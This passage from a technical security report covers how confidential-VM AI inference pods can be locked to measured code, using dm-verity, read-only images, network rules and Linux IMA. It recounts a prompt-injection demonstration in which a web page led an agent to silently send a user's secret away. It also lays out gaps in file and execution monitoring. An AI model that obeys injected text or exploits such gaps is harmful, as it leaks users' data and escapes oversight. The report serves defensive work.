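Red Hat's *Skip the JITters* (2026) instead describes a tool called Model Cache Vault (MCV), which packs a whole vLLM or Triton cache into a container image. The operator signs the image with Cosign, a common tool for signing containers, and uploads it to a registry. On another machine, MCV downloads the image and compares its labels, which give details such as the GPU's maker and architecture, with that machine's GPU. If they are compatible, MCV extracts the files.

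Red Hat tested this with Llama 3.1 8B on a machine with two AMD GPUs. The server took 112 seconds to start without a cache and just over 62 seconds with a cache that MCV had extracted beforehand, which is about 1.8 times as fast. Other models may benefit more or less.

The developers preferred a cache to compiling everything in advance because a server with no suitable cache can still compile its own kernels. This is convenient for operators, but it means that one pod may load cached kernels while another with the same launch evidence compiles its own.

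Unlike the signed Triton cache, MCV can package vLLM's cache as well as Triton's. The signature covers the container image, but not the files once MCV has extracted them. vLLM loads those files without checking them, so the operator has to extract them to storage that only the confidential VM can write to.

A small change could make the launch evidence cover the cache as firmly as it covers the server. Red Hat's extraction example refers to the cache image by the tag "latest". If the attested start command used the image's digest instead, and a measured program checked the image against it before extracting anything, the digest would pin the entire cache. An operator with several types of GPU could list one digest for each and have the start script select the right one, as with the hashed package lists for different CUDA versions.

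The operator could also copy the cache into the server image, so there would be nothing to download. The operator would have to build that image on a machine with the same type of GPU and rebuild it whenever a change to vLLM, PyTorch or the settings invalidated the cache. Separate cache images allow one server image for all GPU types, which may justify the extra digest check.

### Whether compilation ends before the first request

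Early versions of vLLM's *torch.compile integration* document, and a later one, guarantee that all compilation finishes before the server accepts requests and that no request triggers more, which would cause sudden delays for users. If this guarantee held for every kernel, the set of kernels would be complete once the server was ready. A measured program could then hash all the caches once and extend a measurement register with the result before letting requests in.

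vLLM keeps the guarantee for code from torch.compile by dropping PyTorch's "guards" on input shapes. Guards are conditions on the inputs that PyTorch attaches to compiled code, and PyTorch compiles again if an input doesn't satisfy them. The vLLM project acknowledges that dropping them can be unsafe in the default mode, because the compiled code may depend on a condition that no longer holds. A stricter mode prevents PyTorch from relying on such conditions, but it may miss some optimisations.

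The guarantee no longer holds for all the other kernels. vLLM now includes a monitor for kernels that compile during inference, after warm-up. It reports missing cache entries or inputs of an unexpected shape as the cause of these late compilations. In the hospital's pod, an unusually long referral letter might trigger one.

By default, the monitor only logs a warning. With the option "--jit-monitor-mode=error", the server raises an error instead, and a verifier can check for this option in the start command. This option doesn't restore the full guarantee. The monitor covers Triton and three other kernel compilers, but not FlashInfer's builds with nvcc. On AMD GPUs, it also leaves out TileLang, one of the four. It doesn't report kernels that the server loads from disk for FlyDSL, another of the four. vLLM's developers designed the monitor to find the causes of slow responses, and these gaps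 matter less for that purpose.

An operator could get close to a fixed set of kernels by putting FlashInfer's binaries in the image and running the monitor in error mode. Hashing the caches at the end of the warm-up would be of limited use. The server has loaded its kernels by then, so the hash would cover the files on disk but not necessarily the code on the GPU. After a cold start with measured source and compiler, the hash would also add little, because the kernels already follow from the launch evidence. If kernels differ between machines, the verifier has no expected value to compare the hash with.

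A single measurement is more useful before a warm start. The operator generates one cache for each type of GPU, tests it and puts its digest in the image. A measured program then checks the files against the digest before vLLM loads them. The files must be protected from changes between the check and loading, which is one reason to mount the cache read-only. Linux's IMA could also record these files, but only if its rules cover files that a program reads as data.

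## Read-only images and restricted network access

The packages, model code, skills and kernels in the hospital's pod all arrive over a network or from a disk, and the container keeps most of them somewhere it can write. An operator can therefore build all the necessary code into the measured image, then stop the running container from adding more by making its file system read-only and restricting its network access. Neither restriction is enough alone, because a container that can't write to its disk can still download a script into memory and run it, and a container without a network can still run code that someone left on a shared disk.

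### How dm-verity checks a disk

In Parma, the untrusted host supplies the image layers as virtual disks, and dm-verity checks them against hashes in the attested policy. dm-verity uses a hash tree, which lets Linux check each block of data as it reads it. With a single hash of the whole disk, the VM would have to read everything before starting the container, and the host could change the disk afterwards.

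Suppose a layer has four blocks, D1 to D4. Whoever builds the image computes three levels of hashes:

h1 = hash(D1), h2 = hash(D2), h3 = hash(D3), h4 = hash(D4)

h12 = hash(h1, h2), h34 = hash(h3, h4)

root = hash(h12, h34)

The policy contains only the root. The host stores the blocks and all the other hashes. When Python reads a library file in block D3, the check goes as follows:

1. Linux reads D3 from the host's disk and hashes it to get h3.
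2. It reads h4 from the disk and computes h34 from the two.
3. It reads h12 from the disk, combines it with h34 and compares the result with the root in the policy.

If the host has changed D3, the result doesn't match the root, and Linux returns an error instead of the data. The host can't make the result match by supplying false values for h4 or h12, because it would have to find two different inputs with the same hash. Linux doesn't need to read D1, D2 or D4 to check D3.

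On a real disk, blocks are usually 4,096 bytes and each hash takes 32 bytes, so one block of the tree holds 128 hashes instead of two. A 10-gibibyte image has about 2.6 million data blocks but only four levels of hashes, which add less than 1% to its size. Linux also keeps already-checked hashes in the VM's encrypted memory, so it rarely has to check all the way up to the root.

### From read-only layers to a read-only root

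dm-verity protects the image layers, but a container normally sees more than those. Johnson and colleagues describe how Parma's guest agent stacks the layers and puts a writable scratch layer on top. The VM encrypts the scratch layer and checks its integrity, so the host can't read or alter it. Programs in the container can write to it freely, however. If the start script upgrades vLLM, pip writes the new files to the scratch layer, where they hide the originals. dm-verity reports no error, because the original files haven't changed.

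A read-only root file system removes that scratch layer or makes it unwritable. In Kubernetes, this is one setting in the pod's description. A verifier has to find the setting in the attested policy, because the host could ignore a setting that appears only in the description. With the setting enforced, pip can't replace vLLM. By default, pip then tries to install to a folder in the user's home directory, which also fails if that directory is read-only.

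Few AI services can run without any writable storage, so the operator has to make exceptions:

| Writable place | Why the service needs it | Code that could end up there |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary folder | Uploaded documents, intermediate files | Scripts, packages installed to a custom path |
| Cache folders | Compiled kernels, tokenizer files, models | Kernels, a model repository's Python files |
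| Mounted volumes | Data that must survive a restart | Anything that another writer leaves there |
| Agent's workspace | Notes and settings | Skills, lists of tool servers, standing instructions |

The operator can keep the first two in the VM's memory instead of on a disk. Memory-backed storage starts empty and disappears when the pod stops, and the host can't reach it. This prevents an attacker from planting a kernel on the shared disk between two starts. It doesn't restrict programs in the pod, which can still download a file and save it there. Python can also receive a program as text over a network connection and execute it without saving a file.

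### What a no-execute mount stops

Linux can mount a writable folder with an option called "noexec", which forbids running programs from it. Suppose an attacker gets two files into such a folder at /tmp, a compiled program called "miner" and a Python script called "tool.py":

| Command | Result |
|---|---|
| `/tmp/miner` | Linux refuses |
| `/tmp/tool.py` | Linux refuses |
| `python /tmp/tool.py` | The script runs |

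In the third case, Linux starts Python, which is in the read-only image and has permission to run. Python then reads tool.py as it would any text file. A shell can run a script in the same way. Recent kernels let interpreters check whether they should run a file, but this only works if the interpreter uses the check. The operator can't leave Python out of the image, because vLLM is a Python program.

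The option does stop compiled libraries, because Linux also blocks loading executable code from /tmp into a running process. A Python package that contains compiled C code will therefore fail, though one written purely in Python will work. A GPU kernel will still load, since the server reads it as data and passes it to the graphics driver.

This division causes a problem for an inference server because the compiled stubs that start Triton's kernels run on the main processor. If the cache folder is no-execute, freshly compiled stubs should fail to load, even though they are legitimate. The operator then has to build the finished kernels and stubs into the image or leave one folder executable.

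Settings that arrive after launch can also change which code a program in a fixed image loads. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes such a flaw in the confidential VMs that Meta uses to summarise WhatsApp messages. The VMs loaded files of environment variables after the measurement. An insider at Meta could have set LD_PRELOAD, which makes Linux load a chosen library into each program it starts, and the attestation would still have passed. Meta now limits which characters the variables can contain and rejects dangerous variables such as LD_PRELOAD. Python has a similar variable, PYTHONPATH, which adds to the folders it searches for packages. A policy that fixes the image but lets the host choose environment variables would not stop the host from using either variable to change which code loads.

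### What CORDE can still load

Shiina and colleagues, whose model loader checks weights against digests in the image, built a service around it called CORDE. CORDE comes close to the read-only design. It runs three containers in one confidential VM under Confidential Containers: an agent program, vLLM, and a proxy that handles attestation and encrypted connections. The attestation evidence covers the image digests, start commands and mounts. The containers have read-only root file systems and memory-backed temporary storage. Shiina and colleagues chose this arrangement to keep unencrypted data off the host's disks, but it also prevents the containers from changing their own installed code.

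Most of the code that the hospital's pod loads after launch has no counterpart in CORDE. CORDE's agent is a compiled Rust program, so it has no Python packages to install. Its tools run on MCP servers outside the VM, and the loader pins the files of the agent's model, Qwen3-32B.

vLLM can still produce or load new code. It is a Python program with writable temporary storage, so it could run a script from there. Any kernels that the image lacks would have to go there too. Since that storage starts empty, no earlier run can have left a bad kernel behind, but vLLM also has to compile those kernels again at every start.

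Shiina and colleagues note that running software in a confidential VM doesn't restrict its network traffic. They check the agent program for code that could send out user data without permission, but they trust vLLM not to communicate outside the service. Their checks would therefore miss any code in vLLM that secretly downloads files. An auditor could look for such code in the image, because the image digest fixes vLLM's files.

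Text from outside can still redirect the agent, even when all the measured code is running as intended. In a demonstration of this, a user gave the agent a secret and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained an instruction to send the secret to another address, and the agent obeyed without mentioning it in its answer.

CORDE addresses this by requiring the agent program to log the exact contents, the recipient and the reason before any user data leaves the VM. The user can inspect the log, and the leak in the demonstration appeared there. The log is of limited help with incoming data, however, because it covers only user data that leaves. Setting up a connection to a tool server involves no user data, so the agent program can do it without a log entry, and a changed tool description could arrive that way.

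### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple runs a much stricter design in production. Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles AI requests from iPhones and Macs that are too demanding for the device. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which introduced the system in June 2024, all code that can run on a server must be in a trust cache, a list of the hashes of approved programs. Apple signs the list and approves it for that particular server. The Secure Enclave, a security processor, then loads the list so that nobody can add to it while the server is running.

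According to Apple's *Trust caches*, whenever a program starts on a Mac, or loads executable code into a running process, the system hashes a summary of the code and looks for the result in the list. Unlike a no-execute mount, which blocks programs by location, a trust cache blocks them by content, so an unapproved program can't run from any folder.

PCC servers also forbid memory in which a process can write new machine code and then run it, which JIT compilers need. Under such a rule, vLLM would lose much of its speed, if it ran at all. Apple could adopt the rule because it wrote its own inference software for its own chips in Swift, a compiled language. Apple also left out remote shells and debugging tools. Leaving them out matters because a trust cache, like a no-execute mount, doesn't stop a permitted general-purpose interpreter from reading a new script as data and running it.

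The servers still have a writable data volume. The Secure Enclave encrypts it with a new random key at every reboot, which makes the old contents unreadable. In 2026, Cyber Security News reported a flaw in darwin-init, a program that runs with full privileges while a server starts. A malicious archive could make it write files outside the intended folder and onto the data volume, where they could survive a restart of the server's software. MITRE's *CVE 2026 20685* (2026), the official record, lists the flaw as fixed in release 5E290.3. The trust cache should still have blocked a planted program from running, but it doesn't check settings files.

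The contents list of Apple's current security guide, as captured by ConductAtlas, includes a chapter on properties that operators can configure at run time and assets that servers receive from the cloud. An auditor of PCC therefore has to determine which programs are approved and what the run-time settings can make them do.

Users' devices send data only to servers whose measurements appear in a public log, and Apple promised to publish the matching software within 90 days. *OpenPcc* (2026), a proposal for a similar service on ordinary hardware, objects that researchers can inspect this software but can't rebuild it, because Apple publishes only part of the source code. It also objects that Apple both runs the service and makes the hardware that attests to it.

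The second objection became weaker in June 2026, when Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some requests would run in Google's data centres, on Intel processors with TDX and on Nvidia GPUs. Attestation there depends on at least two independent vendors for components that could leak user data. Apple's devices still accept only software that Apple has approved. Apple didn't specify in the announcement whether the ban on JIT compilation also applies there.

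### Four kinds of network rule

Few operators can write their own inference software, so they have to rely more on the network half of the approach. An egress restriction is a rule that limits which outside addresses a container may contact. The options differ in what they allow the pod to download:

| Rule | What the pod can still download | Does it fix the bytes? |
|---|---|---|
| No outgoing connections | Nothing | Yes, because no download takes place |
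| Offline flags in the libraries | Anything requested by code that ignores the flags | No |
| Allowlist of addresses | Anything the permitted sites send | No |
| Proxy that checks digests | Files on a measured list | Yes |

An inference server can run with no outgoing connections, because users connect to it and it only has to reply. If the start script still contains "pip install litellm", the installation fails visibly. Users' requests still bring in new text, so a referral letter in a request, for example, can contain instructions for the agent.

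**Offline flags.** Hugging Face's libraries stop contacting the site when the variable HF_HUB_OFFLINE is set, and uv has an "--offline" option. pip's nearest equivalent, "--no-index", stops it from searching an index but not from fetching a package whose full address is in the command. These flags help catch forgotten downloads but, like vLLM's trust_remote_code switch, they affect only code that checks them, so the malicious LiteLLM release would have contacted its server anyway.

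With an **allowlist**, the operator might permit connections only to PyPI, Hugging Face and the hospital's laboratory server. This restricts where downloads come from, but not what they contain. Both malicious versions of LiteLLM came from PyPI, so the allowlist would have let the pod install them. It would have blocked the next step, in which the malware sent stolen keys to the attackers' domain. But malware can sometimes send data out through a permitted site, for example by uploading it to an account there.

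In a confidential VM, an allowlist of IP addresses doesn't guarantee even the source of the code. The host carries every packet, so it can impersonate any address. The pod also has to check the server's TLS certificate, which proves that the server controls the domain name. A rule based on domain names also avoids problems with large content delivery networks, where thousands of unrelated sites share the same addresses.

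**A digest-checking proxy.** The operator can route all downloads through one small program in the VM, whose measured configuration lists each permitted file and its hash. A download then takes four steps:

1. The container asks the proxy for a file, because it has no other way to reach the network.
2. The proxy looks up the file's address and refuses if the address isn't on the list.
3. It downloads the complete file to storage that the container can't write to, and hashes it.
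4. If the hash matches, the proxy passes the file on. Otherwise it deletes the file and returns an error.

The proxy has to see the file unencrypted, so the container can't have a private TLS connection straight to PyPI. The proxy also can't pin pages that change often, such as PyPI's list of a package's releases, so it has to generate its own versions from the permitted files.

With the proxy, a forgotten pin causes an error instead of the unchecked download that can happen with separate pins in pip, Hugging Face's libraries and npx. Pip's hash-checked requirements can supply part of the proxy's list of digests. The proxy can't check web searches or other requests whose responses aren't known in advance. If the agent needs those, the operator has to allow some destinations without a digest check, and code can arrive from them too.

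### Who enforces the rule

Kubernetes network policies and cloud providers' firewalls normally work outside the confidential VM. They are useful against an outside attacker who has broken into the container, but the hospital cannot verify that they are in force, because the host can switch them off without changing the VM's launch measurement or its container policy. Testing from outside would not settle this, since the host could enforce the rules during the test and drop them later.

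A firewall rule inside the VM can count as evidence if it is in the measured guest software or the attested configuration, and the measured software applies it before any container starts. The container must also lack the Linux privilege to change firewall settings, and the container policy must not let the host change them through the guest agent.

If the VM instead fetches its allowlist from the operator's server after launch, the evidence covers the program that applies the list but not the list itself. The operator could show auditors a list with three addresses and add a fourth the next day. Two VMs with identical evidence would then have different rules. The operator can avoid this by putting the list in measured content, or by having the VM accept only a list whose digest is in the measured configuration.

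The rule also has to cover every network connection the VM has. heise's *Writing Help* reports that the security company NCC Group found unnecessary network interfaces in the WhatsApp system's protected VMs, which a compromised host could have used to extract data. A firewall that restricts only the interface the operator expects would miss the others, so it should block traffic on all interfaces by default and then permit exceptions.

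The host can always block a permitted connection, and no rule inside the VM can prevent that. For code loading, this is mostly harmless if the start script stops when a download fails. It is dangerous if the script instead uses an older cached copy, or skips a security check because the server that performs it doesn't respond.

### The hospital's pod, rebuilt

With these rules, the operator of the hospital's assistant would do most of the work before the pod starts:

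| Step in the original pod | In the rebuilt pod | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Container starts with a shared disk | Read-only root, no shared disk, temporary storage in memory | Scripts that a program writes to temporary storage |
| Script installs LiteLLM by name | The image contains LiteLLM and its dependencies, installed from a hashed list | Flaws or malware already in the approved files |
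| vLLM downloads a model repository | A measured loader checks every file, including any Python, against digests in the image | What the model does with a given text |
| Server compiles kernels and reuses old ones | The image contains FlashInfer's binaries and a tested cache for each GPU type | Kernels compiled for unexpected inputs |
| Agent adds skills | The image contains the permitted skills and tool servers | Programs that the model writes, text from outside |

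The operator downloads FlashInfer's binaries while building the image. The VM's firewall allows outgoing connections to the laboratory server and to the digest-checking proxy, which fetches the model. The policy fixes the environment variables that affect where Python and Linux look for code.

If this pod had started at 11:00 on the day of the LiteLLM attack, it would have run the same LiteLLM version as if it had started at 10:30. SafeDep's formatting skill would have failed when uv tried to fetch the package halo4, and the agent could not have opened the documentation page that Air Security's researchers altered.

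If the operator had built the image at 11:00 from an unpinned list, the malicious LiteLLM would be in it. If the hospital had then approved the new digest, the evidence would match it. The firewall would still stop the malware from reaching its own server. Investigators could retrieve the image by its digest weeks later and find the malicious file, which they could not do for the original pod.

### Size, rebuilds and lost functions

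The rebuilt image is large because it now contains PyTorch, the GPU libraries and FlashInfer's machine code. Model weights are even larger. A model with 32 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs about 64 gigabytes. If the pod keeps the downloaded files in memory-backed storage, the VM can't use that memory for anything else until the files are deleted. Shiina and colleagues ran their service on a VM with 320 gibibytes of memory.

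The operator can put the weights on a separate disk protected by dm-verity, with its own root hash in the measured configuration. The VM then reads the weights as it needs them, without downloading them or holding a second copy in memory. Changes to the server's code no longer affect this disk, and many pods can share it because none of them can write to it.

Every update requires a rebuild. When vLLM's developers fix a security flaw, the operator has to build and test a new image, and the pods keep running the flawed version in the meantime. The delay is longer if a hospital wants to review each image before sending it patient notes.

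Old images are a problem too, because their evidence remains genuine after someone finds a flaw in them. A host could start last year's image, and a verifier with an outdated list would accept it. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes confidential VMs with a trusted clock, so they can enforce expiry dates and revocations without relying on the host's time. The hospital could get much the same protection by promptly removing old digests from its list.

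A fixed image also helps only if someone can find out what it contains. The best method is to rebuild it from source and compare the digests, but small differences between builds, such as timestamps, can change the digest. Trail of Bits reports that Meta has made progress on this problem, although full reproducibility remains difficult. *OpenPcc* compares six existing designs. None gives an outside operator a complete service to rebuild from source and run, though some of the academic prototypes offer parts of one.

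The loss of functions is the most serious drawback for agents. The hospital's assistant can no longer install a new skill, search the web or read the current documentation for a tool. Shiina and colleagues argue that banning outside services would limit an agent's usefulness too much. They designed their log to let users permit such traffic and inspect it afterwards.

### A separate sandbox for the changeable part

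The usual reply to this objection is that only part of the system has to stay fixed. The operator can keep the patient notes, the keys and the main agent in the read-only pod, and run new packages, unreviewed skills and model-written programs only in a sandbox, much as the two-agent setup separates reviewed skills from unreviewed ones.

The strength of this arrangement depends on the boundary. A restricted process in the same container starts fastest, but it shares files and a Linux kernel with the main agent, so the operator has to close many routes between them. A second container in the same pod has its own files but shares the pod's network, so it can contact the model server and the proxy as if it were the agent. A separate VM shares neither the kernel nor the pod's network, but it uses more memory and starts more slowly.

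A separate VM can also protect keys. Apple says that in the version of PCC that runs at Google, a separate confidential VM holds the attested keys and receives no outside input. An attacker who takes over the inference software would still have to cross a VM boundary to reach the keys. The hospital could use both arrangements, with one VM for the keys, one for the agent and one for untrusted code.

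Each sandbox should have patient data or network access, but never both. If a doctor wants a chart of a patient's kidney function, the main agent can send the relevant numbers to a sandbox with no network access, which returns an image and shuts down. If the doctor wants to know about a new drug, the agent can send a general question to a sandbox that can search the web and install tools. The question can still reveal something about the patient, so the measured software should limit what the question may contain.

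The sandbox must return results to the main agent, and those results can carry an attack. A malicious program in the chart sandbox can't contact its author directly, but it could return a sentence telling the agent to attach the patient's record to its next laboratory request, much as the café's web page redirected the agent in CORDE. The main pod can reduce this risk by accepting results only in a narrow format, such as an image of a fixed size or a table of numbers, and by keeping its own list of permitted destinations short.

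## Measuring files as they are loaded with Linux IMA

Even the rebuilt pod has temporary storage where new code can appear, and some hospitals will want an agent that adds packages or skills as it works. The remaining remedy is to let new files load but record each one, so that a verifier can see what the pod has run. Linux has a mechanism for this called the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which dates from 2004 according to *PDRIMA* (2025).

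### How a file gets into the log

IMA is part of the Linux kernel. Its policy is a list of rules that select events, such as "a program starts" or "root reads a file". (Root is Linux's administrator account.) As Ferro, Bravi and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Container Attestation*, explain, IMA has hooks in the system calls that programs use to open files, and it acts before the program gets the contents:

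1. A program asks Linux to run a file, read it, or map it into memory, which is how Linux loads shared libraries.
2. The kernel compares the request with the IMA policy. If no rule matches, IMA records nothing.
3. If a rule matches, the kernel hashes the file.
4. It adds a line to the log with the file's hash and path.
5. It extends a measurement register with a hash of that line.
6. Linux carries out the request.

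Because of this order, a malicious program's hash is in the register before its first instruction runs, and the program can't remove it.

On a physical machine, the register is in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that typically has 24 such registers. IMA normally uses register 10. When a verifier sends a random number, the TPM signs it together with the register's value, and the machine returns the signed result with the log. A confidential VM needs a substitute for the chip, either a virtual TPM that the host can't tamper with or a register in the confidential hardware, such as those in Intel TDX.

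The launch measurement covers the VM's kernel, and therefore IMA's own code. The IMA policy should be in measured content too. Otherwise, a verifier who finds no record of a file can't tell whether the file never loaded or the policy excluded it.

### A package that appears after launch

Suppose the policy records every program that starts and every library that Linux maps as executable. The pod starts Python at 9:00. At 14:00, the agent installs a package for handling tables, which contains a compiled library. Leaving out the lines from booting, the log now has two entries:

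| Time | File | Hash of the file | Hash of the log line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | `/usr/bin/python3` | *p* | *P* |
| 14:00 | `/opt/agent/fasttable.so` | *f* | *F* |

If the register starts at zero, it takes these values:

after Python starts: R1 = hash(0, *P*)

after the library loads: R2 = hash(R1, *F*)

If the hospital checks the pod at 10:00, it receives a one-line log and a signed R1. It replays the log, gets R1, and finds *p* on its list of approved files. If it checks again at 15:00, it receives a two-line log and a signed R2. Replaying the log gives R2, but *f* isn't on the list. The launch measurement, policy hash and image digest are the same at both times, so the new library appears only in the IMA log.

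If the library is malicious and deletes its own line from the log, the hospital's replay gives R1, which doesn't match the signed R2. Replacing *f* with the hash of a harmless library also causes a mismatch. But a restart resets the register, and the new log doesn't cover the previous session, so the hospital has to save each log with its signed value if it wants to investigate later.

### Recording a file and blocking it

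IMA can also block files through appraisal, which compares a file's hash with a reference value and denies access if they differ. Measurement stores the hash in the log. The IMA developer Roberto Sassu draws this distinction in the mailing-list thread that Salaün (2025) opened with *Add O_DENY_WRITE*.

The kernel keeps the reference value in the file's metadata, as either a plain hash or a signed one. Plain hashes would not have kept out the malicious LiteLLM packages. According to the IMA documentation, the kernel checks the hash when a program reads the file and updates it after a program writes to the file, even if the file is new. When pip saved a malicious module, the kernel would have stored a matching hash and accepted the module from then on. Plain hashes are more useful against someone who changes the disk while the system is off, provided that person can't also change the stored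 hash.

With signatures, the operator signs the approved files and puts the public key in measured content. The kernel then refuses any file covered by the policy that lacks a valid signature. This restricts the agent just as a fixed list of skills would. Measurement lets the agent load the file and leaves the decision to the verifier.

### Checking the log with Keylime

Keylime, an open-source CNCF project, automates the verifier's side. A small program on the monitored machine sends the IMA log and the signed register to a Keylime verifier on another machine. The verifier replays the log and compares each entry with a runtime policy, which is mainly a list of file paths and their accepted hashes.

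Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring* suggests testing by running a script that isn't on the list. In the sample output, the verifier finds 781 acceptable entries and one unknown file, marks the machine as failed and stops polling it.

By then the script has already run. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud*, a 2019 paper on rented physical servers, reports that Keylime can detect a violation in under a second by checking the log and the signed register. Keylime can then isolate the server by revoking its network and disk encryption keys. Malware can still send out a key within a second, so the pod also needs its egress restriction.

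According to Keylime's *Attestation Security*, Keylime supports only TPM-based evidence. The hospital would need a virtual TPM in the confidential VM and would have to check separately that the TPM belongs to that VM.

### What each kind of policy records

Keylime's demonstration policy records programs as they start, files that Linux maps as executable, and kernel modules. The policy in the bare-metal paper recorded every file that anyone executed and every file that root read. These choices produce very different logs for the hospital's pod:

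| Code | Execution only | Plus executable mappings | Plus all reads by root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled program, such as uv | Logged | Logged | Logged |
| Compiled library in a Python package | Missing | Logged | Logged |
| Python module | Missing | Missing | Logged if Python runs as root |
| Skill's instructions | Missing | Missing | Logged if the agent runs as root |
| Cached GPU kernel in a data file | Missing | Missing | Logged if the server runs as root |
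| Code that Python receives over the network and never saves | Missing | Missing | Missing |

Native libraries are the easiest case for IMA, because Linux has to map them as executable before a process can use them. Linux also has to map the compiled stubs that start Triton's kernels as executable.

The kernel treats Python modules as ordinary text files. A policy that measures only executed files and executable mappings would therefore have missed the malicious code in both March versions of LiteLLM. The hospital would have seen an entry for Python and perhaps for other programs that the malware started.

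**Skill text** is even harder to separate from data, because nothing marks SKILL.md as a file that controls an agent. *PDRIMA* mentions USIM, a research system that measures text files outside IMA's coverage. A similar system could record skills if it were given the locations where the agent keeps them.

IMA records **cached GPU binaries** stored in data files only if it has a rule for reads, but the rule for executable mappings covers those inside shared libraries.

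Operators often run services under an ordinary account to limit the damage from a break-in. The broadest policy's rule about root then misses everything the service reads. The operator can write an IMA rule for the service's account, but that rule also records patient documents that the service opens. A file name in the log could identify a patient, and anyone with a copy of the document could use its hash to confirm that the pod had opened it. The operator can avoid this by keeping code and documents on separate file systems and limiting the rule to the one with code.

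Keylime's demonstration policy also skips several types of file system, two of which, overlayfs and tmpfs, matter for containers. Container software commonly uses overlayfs to stack image layers under a writable layer, and a comment in the policy says that with containers "we almost always want to ignore them". Tmpfs is Linux's usual memory-backed storage.

If the operator copied this policy into the hospital's VM, IMA would log nothing that the container loaded from overlayfs or tmpfs, not even compiled libraries. Skipping overlayfs does little harm if the container's root is read-only, because the image digest already covers those files. If the container has a writable layer, skipping overlayfs would leave any package that pip installed there out of the log. Skipping tmpfs is worse for the rebuilt pod, which keeps all its temporary files there.

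### The mailing-list exchange of February 2025

Nicholas Wang, of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (UIUC), raised these limits on the Linux integrity mailing list on 13 February 2025. He and his colleagues had tested IMA with Keylime in a simulated deployment, and he asked the kernel developers about gaps that his team might not be able to close outside the kernel.

The most important gap for AI services concerns scripts, and it resembles the one in no-execute mounts. IMA records a script that someone runs directly, but if someone passes the script to Python as an argument, the execution rule records only the interpreter. Most Python services start the second way, as do the helper scripts in many skills.

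Wang considered a rule to measure all file reads but suspected that it would be unmanageable and too slow. But in the bare-metal paper's test, compiling the Linux kernel as root, so that IMA measured all the activity, caused no noticeable slowdown. Compiling mostly involves small files, though, while the hospital's server also reads about 64 gigabytes of model weights. If the processor hashes a gigabyte per second, that adds about a minute to startup. Managing the measurements is probably harder than producing them, because each data file adds an entry that the verifier has to recognise or ignore.

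Wang also pointed out that IMA normally doesn't log an unchanged file again. The log shows which files have loaded since the last restart, but not how often or in which order the pod later used them. If the operator updates a program while the pod is running, the log has an entry for each version. Switching back to the old version might not add another entry, so the verifier can't be sure which version is in use. Moving a file within the same file system doesn't add an entry either, so verifiers should judge a file by its hash and not by the folder it was in when IMA first recorded it.

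IMA's developers largely accepted these points. They said that IMA records what a process has read, wherever the file was, and doesn't guarantee paths. They agreed that they still needed a good way to detect a return to an old version. They had discussed measuring files again after a set time, but nobody had submitted the code. They regarded memory-backed storage as a problem of run-time rather than load-time integrity, because it starts empty and the running system fills it. This gives the hospital little reassurance, because its concern is what the running system puts there.

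For scripts, the developers had a more concrete answer in Linux 6.14, which was then about to come out.

### Letting an interpreter ask the kernel

Linux 6.14 added a flag called AT_EXECVE_CHECK to the system call that starts programs. With this flag, the kernel performs the usual checks for running a file but doesn't run it. The developers also changed IMA so that the check triggers a measurement. If Python supported it, loading a script would go like this:

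1. Python opens the script and asks the kernel whether it could execute that file.
2. The kernel checks the file's permissions and the system's security rules. IMA hashes the file and logs it if the policy covers execution.
3. The kernel returns its answer to Python.
4. Python either runs the script or refuses, depending on the answer and on two settings for the process.

The Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* describes the two settings. Under the first, an interpreter should refuse any file that fails the check. Under the second, it should refuse code from a command line or an interactive session. This second setting would stop an agent from passing its own code directly to Python, which leaves IMA no file to hash. The documentation recommends that interpreters make the check even when both settings are off, which lets an operator collect measurements before blocking anything.

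An interpreter should check every file it treats as code. For Python, this includes imported modules as well as the main script. Module files usually lack execute permission, so an operator who turned on the first setting would also have to grant it to each approved module.

Slides from the 2024 Linux Plumbers Conference list Python, Perl, Bash and the C library among the programs that need changes before they can make the check. In the summary of an August 2025 talk, Mickaël Salaün, the Microsoft engineer behind the check, still described these changes as the next step.

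Python's official interpreter is unlikely to adopt it soon. In *Adding support for Linux IMA (Integrity Measurement Architecture)*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, a contributor proposed adding the check and the two settings. The reply was that this didn't seem to be under consideration, partly because such a feature would imply a promise of complete security that the project doesn't have the staff to keep.

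The reply suggested instead using audit hooks, which are functions that Python calls before certain actions, such as opening a file of code. An operator can build a version of Python that registers a hook at startup to query the kernel about each module. If the image contains this interpreter, the image digest covers it, and a verifier can establish that it makes the check. Audit hooks have also had gaps, including one that affected some compiled Python files and is listed in dbugs' *Zoobaa* as CVE-2026-2297.

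Andy Lutomirski, another kernel developer, objected in Salaün's thread that an interpreter doesn't specify to the kernel how it will use the file. The kernel might approve a Python script that someone then runs in a different interpreter, where the same text means something else. He compared this to language models, which might describe an image or follow instructions written in it. Salaün replied that the check only determines whether the kernel would execute the file. Lutomirski's objection applies strongly to skills, because the same paragraph can be harmless documentation for one agent and an instruction for another.

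### The abandoned O_DENY_WRITE proposal

The kernel check has the same timing problem as Triton's signed cache. If someone changed the script after the check but before the interpreter read it, the log would contain the hash of a version that never ran. Linux normally prevents programs from opening an executable file for writing while it is running, but it doesn't do the same for a script that Python reads.

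In August 2025, Salaün proposed a flag called O_DENY_WRITE, which would have let an interpreter block changes to a script while reading it. Christian Brauner, who works on Linux's file-system code, rejected the idea. He argued that interpreters should handle the problem themselves. He also argued that letting programs make arbitrary files unwritable would cause failures elsewhere and invite denial-of-service attacks. Salaün agreed that the approach wasn't good and described the flag as "now abandoned".

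Sassu thought that measurement could work without it. IMA already logs a "violation" when it detects that one program has a file open for writing while another is reading it, so a verifier can see that the recorded hash may be wrong. IMA didn't check for such conflicts when it measured files for execution, because it relied on Linux to prevent them. Sassu proposed adding the check to that part of IMA, since AT_EXECVE_CHECK also uses it for scripts.

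For the hospital's pod, this only matters in writable places, because dm-verity already protects the scripts in the read-only image.

### One log for several containers

IMA was designed for a single machine, and containers on the same machine share a kernel. Ferro and colleagues list the difficulties of using IMA with containers. An ordinary log line doesn't identify the container that loaded the file. A TPM has too few registers to give each container its own, so the containers share one. A customer who wants to verify one container therefore needs the log lines of all the others. The log also keeps growing, because a verifier needs the old lines to recompute the register's value.

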